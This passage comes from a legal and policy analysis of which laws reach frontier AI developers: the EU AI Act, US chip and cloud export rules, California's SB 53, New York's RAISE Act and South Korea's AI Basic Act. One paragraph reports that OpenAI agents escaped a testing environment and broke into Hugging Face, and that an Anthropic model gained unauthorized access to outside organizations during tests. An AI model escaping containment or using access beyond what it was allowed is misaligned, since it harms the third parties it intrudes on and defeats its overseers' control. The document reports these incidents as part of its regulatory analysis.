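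Those plans matter because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the developer places the model on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, reconciles this exemption with the early duties by applying those duties to models "intended for" the market. But a regulator cannot easily prove what a company intends. A developer with no European business could say that it had not decided whether to sell in the EU, and train its model without notifying anyone. If it entered the market a year later, it would have to meet the Act's requirements then, but the Commission could do nothing about a theft that had already happened.

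The answer to the timing objection is therefore convincing for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell nearly everywhere and could hardly claim to have no plans for Europe, but weak for a developer that has never sold there.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Cornelißen sets out the powers it gained on August 2, 2026:

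- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have someone else do so, and demand access for the purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

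A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas the maximum under the Commerce proposal was $10,000. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the €15 million limit applies. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before ordering a measure under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

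The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies, most of them not already in informal contact with the Office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the topics included cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission is therefore using the Act's reach over foreign companies, though so far only to request information.

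Two incidents last summer were a harder test. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices afterward, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The location of the effects matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level".

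By December 6, 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

If the Commission opens proceedings, the research exemption will be central. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers quoted in October replied that the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. Whether it applies should depend largely on which models were involved. The exemption covers testing before a model is placed on the market, so it should not protect tests of a model that Europeans could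 already use. Under the Commission's broad view of what counts as the same model, it should not protect tests of an improved version either. It gives much better protection to tests of an unreleased model from a new pre-training run. Even then, the Commission could argue that the company intended to sell the model and so already had a duty to assess its risks.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further, saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall would stop the supply of a model in Europe, but the developer could still run it in California. If a test there goes wrong, the Commission can penalize the company in Europe but has no power to shut down the computers.

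It also has to find out about such tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups argue that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they call on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. The AI Office has set up channels for whistleblowers and for complaints by companies that build on the models. These could help, but they can't replace measuring a training run in a foreign data center.

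### Cases 1 to 3 under the AI Act

The company in Case 1 trains its model abroad but sells it worldwide, including in the EU, so the Act covers it. The data center's location, the chip owner's nationality and the fact that the engineers work in California make no difference. The company must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and meet the duties for systemic risk. Moving the training run to a foreign subsidiary would not avoid these duties, because whichever company places the model on the European market is its provider.

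The company in Case 2 trains on American computers and sells only in its home country, outside the EU. The Act does not cover the company as long as the model stays there. But if a local customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the company may become the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. To be safe, it would need to put that exclusion in its contracts, even though it never planned to do business in Europe.

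A rule based on sales is weakest in Case 3, where the company refuses European customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the company's terms also forbid others to build the model into products for the EU, the company is not a provider, so it has no duty to notify the Commission, assess the model's risks or protect its weights. The Act also covers some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but that provision does not impose the duties for general-purpose models on the developer. If someone steals the model or uses it to attack a European hospital, Europeans could suffer much the same harm as if the company had sold it in Europe.

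## The case for rules on chips and cloud computing

A company can avoid the AI Act by turning away European customers, but it still needs tens of thousands of specialized chips for a large training run. It must buy these chips or rent them from a cloud provider, so a state can also regulate the run through the company's suppliers.

### Why regulate the suppliers

Few companies can supply computing power on this scale. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent among the largest providers. The United States and its allies also control the manufacture of the most advanced chips. A regulator can supervise a dozen suppliers more easily than it can find developers around the world.

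Regulating suppliers also solves part of the enforcement problem. The government can easily enforce rules against an American cloud provider, and a foreign developer that ignores fines can't keep training once the provider cuts off its access.

The paper compares cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block illegal payments. Providers would similarly have to protect the models on their machines from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, check what customers tell regulators, and refuse service to customers who break the rules.

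Providers already collect much of the necessary information in order to bill their customers. Applying the hardware method of estimating training compute to billing records gives an upper limit on the size of any run the customer could have carried out. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. That seems too high, since the hardware formula gives about 38,000, but very few customers rent even 38,000 chips at once.

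A provider can often also use network traffic and power consumption to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. In one experiment described in the paper, software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves under fairly uniform conditions, and a 5 percent error rate could lead providers to report innocent customers to the government. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider also can't tell what data the developer used or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. Suppliers' records can therefore reveal an undeclared training run, but they provide little evidence of whether the model is safe.

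A customer might split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole run. The paper argues that a threshold slightly above the compute of existing models makes this impractical, because the next generation would need about ten times as much compute and the customer would have to find more than ten large providers. This argument is weaker now that Anthropic has advanced the state of the art with less than 10^26 operations, since a developer that can do the same doesn't need to split its run.

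The bigger weakness is that some developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centers. The cloud provider and its customer are then the same company, which has little reason to report itself. The paper suggests inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for operators of large clusters. The chip seller is still independent, but it knows only that the chips were delivered, not what the developer does with them.

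### Customer checks by US cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report certain foreign customers. The Department published its draft rule on January 29, 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider would have had to report when it knew that a deal could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Under the order, the report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The order's initial training-compute threshold was 10^26 operations. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) gives the reporting deadline as 15 calendar days.

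The draft also required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. It extended both duties to foreign resellers, which hold an account with a US provider and sell its computing power to others. A reseller in Dubai would have had to report its customers' training runs to the American provider, which would have passed the reports to the Department. A provider would have had to stop supplying any reseller that refused to comply.

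This rule complemented the reporting duty for American developers by covering foreigners who trained models on American cloud services. Neither rule would have let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might later misuse it. The Department could have ordered providers to restrict customers or whole countries, but only after finding that those customers or countries used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity.

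Critics doubted that identity checks would catch anyone dangerous, since skilled hackers know how to get around them. Some also warned the Department that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers based elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud* favors this kind of rule but similarly warns that if one country acts alone, customers and providers could move to places with less oversight, and that country's government would then know less about what they were doing. The paper does not estimate how many would move, and it calls for research on the question. Customers with something to hide are the most likely to move, and they are also the ones a government most wants to know about.

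The Department never made the draft binding. The AGORA database of AI policies, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, and with it the instruction to require training reports. The identity checks are based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the Department might still revive them.

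Congress has since considered a milder version. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, describes the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill would help a provider that already suspects misuse and wants to report it, but it would not produce a record of large training runs, because providers would have no duty to look for them.

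### Conditions on exported chips

The United States can also attach conditions to the chips themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on January 15, 2025, would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide, with terms that depended on the destination. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, it also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models and offered special authorizations for approved data centers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that buyers and countries could get large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures.

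This design reaches companies that the cloud proposal would have missed. A Norwegian-owned data center in Norway is not an American cloud provider, but it needs American-controlled chips. The United States could therefore make the owner protect its machines against theft, even if all its customers were Norwegian. In principle, a license could also require the owner to report large training runs.

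The government formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, not in 2025 as most accounts say. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A year after the 2025 announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the watchdog that reviews federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect while the public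 can still comment on it.

### Control of remote access

Export controls traditionally apply when an item crosses a border or changes hands, and neither happens when a foreign developer rents chips over the internet. A bill before Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would extend export controls to such access. Foreign entities would need a license to use controlled items through a cloud network or similar system, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill's definition of remote access covers access by a foreign person, over the internet or another network, to any item under US jurisdiction.

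The bill could therefore apply to chips in American data centers as well as chips abroad. It also goes further than the 2024 cloud proposal, because the government could refuse a license. But it covers only foreign users, so an American developer would not need a license, wherever the chips were.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee. It was still there in August 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the unofficial bill tracker PolicySoup. Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate bill of the same name in December 2025, and it went to the same committee.

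### The foreign-owned data center

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys 50,000 advanced chips, installs them in its own data center near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to anyone who pays. The 2024 proposal would have required nothing of the company, because it is neither an American cloud provider nor a reseller of an American provider's service. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the proposal did not on its face apply to non-US providers. A Chinese developer that could not import the chips could rent them from the Malaysian company. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, described the problem as adversaries "renting what they can't buy."

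The November 2026 rule is the most direct reply. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of those countries. Because the rule covers subsidiaries of Chinese parents, a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

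The duty continues after the chips arrive, so if the Malaysian company begins with local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, it needs a license at that point. Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software online shops use to suggest products.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than a year for a run of 10^25 operations and more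 than ten years for 10^26, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than those the compute thresholds are meant to catch. It also counts linked data centers together, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them.

However, the rule does not cover most of the world's developers. If the Malaysian company's customer is Swiss, Indian or Brazilian, the remote-access provision does not apply, even to a training run of 10^27 operations. The Malaysian company would probably still need a license to buy more chips, because the rule requires one for exports to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The Bureau could attach conditions to that license, but it says it singled out these countries because someone might divert the chips, not because someone might train a dangerous model on them.

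Enforcement depends heavily on whether data centers need more chips. An owner that serves Chinese customers without a license risks losing future supplies, and the Bureau also threatens trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should work well on a company that plans to expand, but an owner content with its present chips has less to lose, at least until they become outdated.

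The legal basis for these rules is also in some doubt. The United States is asserting control over a service that a Malaysian company supplies to a Chinese one in Malaysia, on the ground that the chips came under American export rules. This is close to the weak territorial link that Ryngaert questioned. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legal status of some earlier data center deployments "contestable". If Congress expressly authorized control of remote access, as the Remote Access Security Act would, that control would have a stronger legal basis in American courts, but this would not settle the objection under international law.

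Another reply is to track the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, discusses a bill that would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion, such as location checks or periodic audits. In November 2026 negotiators were considering it for the annual defense bill. Rehman objects that operators who can predict an inspection can move the evidence first. Even perfect location data would not close this gap, because the chips in the Malaysian data center are where they should be, and the government needs to know who is using them.

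*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a more complete answer called a "club approach". The United States and its allies would supply advanced chips only to countries that oversee large training runs in their own data centers. The model is international banking, where countries risk losing access to American banks if they do not follow rules against money laundering. Malaysia would then require its own company to report the Swiss customer, and no American agency would have to regulate a Malaysian business directly. The paper warns that refusing to sell chips could damage the American chip industry. Many governments would also have to agree on what counts as adequate oversight, and none of the American measures described above was an attempt to reach such an agreement.

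### Export policy or safety?

Critics can fairly object that these rules serve American export policy more than AI safety. The November rule's license requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how much compute a run takes, whether the developer has tested the model or how it protects the weights. A reckless Swiss developer may therefore not need the license that a careful Chinese developer does. The Diffusion Rule was partly about economic and strategic advantage too. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says one of the rule's aims was to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

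The objection applies more to the choices these governments made than to supply rules in general. Requiring data centers to guard against theft makes models safer, whatever the government's motive. The 2024 cloud proposal would have produced a list of large foreign training runs, which a safety regulator could have used as easily as an export official. A legislature could also require cloud providers to serve only developers that have carried out certain tests.

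But the available legal powers push American rules toward export policy. The emergency powers behind the cloud proposal apply to dealings with foreigners, and the Defense Production Act lets the government request information but not set up a permanent system of checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that the government would probably need new legislation to oversee domestic developers through their cloud providers. Until Congress passes it, supply rules will mostly cover foreigners, although an accident at an American developer could be just as harmful.

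The emphasis on rivalry may also make a club harder to form. Other governments may suspect that American cloud providers would report on foreign companies for commercial or intelligence purposes. The paper suggests that a provider could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would share some of the information with the United States. That would also ease conflicts with European privacy law. It would not help with China, where a shared system of oversight is least likely.

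### When other countries make the chips

The reach of American supply rules depends on how much developers need American-controlled chips. India, Japan and Britain are all planning more computing capacity of their own, but a national data center full of Nvidia chips still depends on American export policy. The rules stop working only when a developer can get enough good chips from a country that does not take part in them.

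Strict controls give other countries a reason to build a rival chip industry, which may shorten the time the controls remain effective. Falling compute requirements could shorten it further, because a rival industry that can't yet supply a training run of 10^27 operations may be able to supply one of 10^25.

The United States has tried to slow this down by controlling manufacturing as well as sales. Many companies can design a chip, but few factories can make the most advanced ones. The November rule makes it harder for factories to treat advanced chips as unrestricted when the designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a license for them. This could preserve American influence for as long as the leading factories cooperate, but it does not restrict a country that builds its own factories. Supply rules are therefore a poor permanent basis for safety duties, though they could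 be useful for some years, especially if governments use that time to agree on common rules.

### The four cases under supply rules

These rules mostly do not cover the Californian company in Case 1. It is not a foreign customer, and the local firm that rents it the chips is not an American cloud provider, so the 2024 proposal would not have required a report. The November rule's remote-access provision and the Remote Access Security Act both target foreign users. The United States could still impose conditions on the local firm when it buys chips, as the Diffusion Rule would have done, but those conditions would more naturally concern data center security than model testing.

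In Case 2, a foreign company rents computers in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud provider to report the run of 3 × 10^26 operations and the customer's identity to the Commerce Department. The proposal never took effect, so the provider has no such duty now. The November rule does not seem to apply even if the customer is Chinese, because it covers exports and transfers abroad, and these chips never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau require a license.

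The company in Case 3 gains nothing from refusing European customers, since supply rules do not depend on sales. If it is Chinese and rents a large cluster in Malaysia, the data center needs an American license. But this gives the power to the United States, not the EU. The EU could place similar duties on European cloud providers, but these would not affect a company that trains elsewhere on non-European machines.

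Supply rules can also reach Case 4, where only the company's employees use the model. A cloud provider may notice that a customer is running an unreleased model on a large scale, which neither a sales record nor a one-time training report would show. This helps the government only if the company rents its computers and a rule requires the provider to report what it sees. If the company owns its data center, the government has to rely on the chip seller, which can report how many chips it delivered but not what the model is doing.

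## The case for combining hooks: California, New York and South Korea

The Commerce Department's proposal missed foreign developers with American customers, and the AI Act misses developers that turn European customers away. A legislature can close both gaps by writing several alternative hooks into one law, so that a developer has duties if it trains in the state, sells there or uses its model there. New York has passed such a law. South Korea's law reaches similarly far because it depends on effects in the country, while California's has no territorial clause.

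### Why alternatives are hard to escape

If a country's law applies to any developer that trains or sells there, a developer can escape it only by moving its training abroad and giving up its customers in that country. If the law applied only to developers that do both, a developer could escape by taking whichever step was cheaper, which would usually be moving the training run.

The two hooks also make up for each other's weaknesses. The development hook applies before there is anything to sell, and the sales hook covers foreign competitors.

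A pure sales rule gives developers no incentive to move their data centers. Adding a development hook creates that incentive only for developers with no customers in the country. A developer that sells there has the same duties wherever it trains, so it gains nothing by moving its training abroad.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it "in whole or in part" in the state. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

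Under the act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that sells a New York bank access to a model on servers in Oregon has therefore probably deployed it in New York. The act does not define "developed" or "operating". A training run in a data center near Buffalo is clearly development in the state. Because development "in part" is enough, a model trained in Texas may count too if a few engineers in Manhattan fine-tune it. "Operating" should cover a model that runs on computers in New York. It is less certain that the term covers a model that employees in a New York office use on a remote server.

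The act also makes it harder for a parent company to escape the rules by training through a subsidiary. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training", and a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert". A parent that plans a training run and has its subsidiary carry it out would struggle to show that the two are not acting in concert. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A parent therefore cannot avoid these duties by giving the work to a subsidiary with no income.

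A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models in-house. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The penalty for most other violations is up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, or at most 0.6 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

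Combining hooks doesn't help when a model falls below the compute threshold. The original RAISE Act also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, but the amendments removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. A developer can therefore sell Harned's "student" model in New York without taking on duties for that model. But if the developer trains or runs the large "teacher" model in the state, the act covers the teacher even if nobody outside the company uses it.

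### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and was the model for most of New York's amendments. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and does not specify where the training must take place. Taken literally, it applies to a company in Shenzhen that has trained such a model but has never dealt with anyone in California.

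Lawyers doubt that SB 53 reaches so far. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes only that the law "may have extraterritorial application". Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside California. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the law "was explicitly framed to go beyond state borders", but bases this on Governor Gavin Newsom presenting it as a blueprint. That suggests he wanted other governments to copy the law, which is weak evidence that California meant to regulate developers elsewhere.

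The presumption will probably prevail. A court would then have to decide which of the computing, the engineers' work, the company's management or the sale must happen in California, and SB 53 gives it almost no guidance. The question is not urgent while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their head offices in the state, but it would become urgent if one of them moved its headquarters and engineers to Texas.

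### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 4(1) applies the act to activities in South Korea and abroad that affect the domestic market or users in the country, according to a comparison of AI laws by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank.

A rule based on impact covers more than one based on sales. Suppose a Japanese developer sells a model only in Japan, and a customer builds it into a game that becomes popular in Seoul. The developer has no Korean customers, but its model affects Korean users. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can avoid responsibility for such products by clearly excluding the EU market. A Korean regulator could argue that an exclusion clause makes no difference once the model has reached Korean users.

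Other parts of the Korean rules are narrower. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the decree and guidelines apply the safety duties for frontier models only if a model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, represents the state of the art, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The duties fall on the developer that trained the model, and the act defines a developer as an entity that develops and provides AI. A company that provides its model to nobody therefore seems to be outside these duties, whatever effects the model has.

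A large foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists the main tests of size: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in South Korea. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000 according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). That is 0.003 percent of the total revenue threshold. The Ministry of Science and ICT can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which is a more serious threat than the fine if the company has many Korean users but has no effect if it has none. The ministry has generally put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm.

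### The constitutional limit on American states

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may almost never favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Businesses also used to argue that a state law was invalid whenever it controlled in practice what people did in other states. That argument would have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since a developer is likely to write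 one safety plan for the whole country.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices refused to adopt a general rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control business in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, or from their offspring, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost, and the producers objected that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. Five justices voted to dismiss the producers' case entirely. The Court read its earlier decisions as aimed mainly at states that favored their own businesses.

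*Ross* left some limits in place. Most justices kept the balancing test in some form. The Court also distinguished an older case about a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state.

After *Ross*, a duty that a state attaches to sales within its borders is fairly safe. New York can make a developer in Texas publish a safety plan before offering its model to New Yorkers, much as California can set conditions for selling pork from Iowa. Neither AI law favors local companies, and SB 53 burdens California's own developers most. Publishing plans and reporting accidents also cost little compared with a training run, which should help both states under the balancing test.

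A duty attached to training in another state is more open to legal challenge. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* argues that New York's law may be more likely than California's to survive a challenge because of its territorial clause, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* takes the same view. Neither discusses any court decisions, but the argument fits the limits on state laws that remain after *Ross*. If a Texas company trains in Texas and has no staff, computers or customers in New York, the RAISE Act does not apply to it. SB 53, read literally, would regulate the same company even if it had no connection to California.

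The advantage is probably small, though. A court could uphold SB 53 by reading it to cover only developers with a real connection to California, which would give the two laws much the same scope. New York's clause also has a weak point, the words "in part". If a company's only tie to New York is an engineer who works from home in Brooklyn, the state has a poor basis for regulating the whole training run.

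The federal government may bring the test case itself. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a White House order from late 2025 was meant to put pressure on state AI laws the administration considers excessive, partly through an AI Litigation Task Force.

### Overlapping duties and overreach

If many governments write laws with alternative hooks, most large developers will fall under all of them. A company that sells everywhere and discovers that its model has caused a fatal accident would have to report it to South Korea within 24 hours, to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If the accident also poses an imminent risk of further deaths, both American states require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definitions of a reportable incident also differ. South Korea's can include a leak of personal data, while the American ones mostly require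 death, injury or catastrophic harm.

The other objection is overreach. New York's legislature is setting conditions for models used worldwide, and developers and users in Texas had no vote on them. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, warns in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the act's "blunt regulatory mandates" threaten its strengths. The more hooks a law has, the more often it will apply to a company with only a slight connection to the state.

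Common standards reduce the first problem. New York rewrote its law to match California's, so a developer can use one safety plan and one set of risk summaries for both states. But jurisdictions that adopt a common standard can easily settle on the weaker one. According to Cooley, New York's original act required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amendments that matched it to California's law dropped both.

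Mutual recognition, in which one government accepts compliance with another's equivalent rules, does not require identical laws. California and New York both have a limited version of it for accident reports. The state office may designate a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent" to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then meet the state duty by following the federal rule. Breaking the federal rule also violates state law, so the state can still punish the developer. New York also requires a copy of each report.

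These provisions do not extend to the rest of either law, and neither state recognizes the other's rules or those of a foreign country. According to Eichen, South Korea accepts some foreign paperwork for AI in sensitive fields like health care and hiring, such as the AI Act's assessments of effects on fundamental rights. Eichen mentions no such arrangement for the frontier-model duties. Mutual recognition is a good reply to the objection about overlap, but legislators have barely tried it.

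It answers the charge of overreach less fully. If New York accepted the reports a developer already files with a strict regulator at home, it would intrude very little on that regulator's authority. If the home country has no comparable rule, New York has nothing to recognize and must either impose its own duties or leave the model unregulated, but this is also where it has the best reason to act. The objection is strongest against duties based on a trivial connection, and a legislature could meet it by requiring that a substantial part of the training take place locally or that the model have a minimum number of local users.

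### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national law. Accounts of this year's proposals are clearer about when a duty would begin than about which developers it would apply to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in November that would let the government block risky training and put evaluators inside the labs. Both measures would apply before any sale, so in substance they are triggered by development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the rules as meant for "all frontier AI companies", which leaves open whether a foreign company would count. Amodei's June proposal asked for mandatory testing for risks that included loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*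 (2026). Both risks can arise before a developer releases a model.

Other proposals attach to release, as the MONITOR Act does. A June framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed would require that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, evaluate a model before release. The center could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. The SAFE AI Act goes further than either because its tests would also come before internal use.

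None of these triggers settles how far a law would reach abroad. If Congress requires tests "before release" and adds nothing about foreign developers, courts will presume that the law applies only within the United States. The law should still cover a foreign company that releases its model to American customers, but probably not one that only trains abroad.

Several proposals would also override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state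 laws with a rule that applied only from release, the federal government would have stronger powers over models on sale, but the states would stop receiving reports about models that developers use only in-house.

### The four cases under the three laws

Revenue matters for the American laws, so we assume that each company is a large developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. We also assume that each model meets South Korea's two extra criteria.

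All three laws cover the company in Case 1, which directs its training run from California and sells worldwide, even though it trains in a foreign data center. Its engineers and head office give it a strong connection to California, its sales to New Yorkers count as deployment in New York, and its Korean customers bring it under the Korean act. To escape just New York's law, the company would have to refuse every customer in the state and keep its engineers and computers out of it.

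In Case 2, where a foreign company rents American computers and sells only at home, the state the computers are in determines which American laws apply. If they are in New York, the company develops its model there and must file a disclosure statement, even though it has no American staff or customers. If they are in California, SB 53 probably applies. If they are in Virginia, the RAISE Act does not apply and SB 53 very likely does not either, so the company can avoid both laws without leaving the United States. A federal law with the same hooks would close that gap. The Korean act applies only if the company's home market is South Korea or its model otherwise reaches Korean users. Even where New York's law applies, the state would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets.

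The company in Case 3 gains nothing under these laws by refusing European customers, because it still sells in the United States and South Korea. If it refused New Yorkers, the RAISE Act would still cover it as long as it trained or ran the model in the state. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for a company that trains in Europe and sells only elsewhere. If the company in Case 3 refused Koreans, it might still fall under the Korean act through other companies' products, but the ministry would have no service to suspend and could impose only a very small fine.

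In Case 4, where only employees use the model, both American laws can apply because neither requires a sale. SB 53 covers the company if it has a sufficient connection to California, and the RAISE Act covers it if any of the development or operation takes place in New York. The assumption about revenue matters here because a company that sells nothing may earn far less than $500 million, and it would then owe neither state the regular summaries of in-house risks. It would still have to report serious accidents, but the main penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers. The Korean act probably does not apply, since the company does not provide its model to anyone.

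## Would developers move training abroad to avoid a rule?

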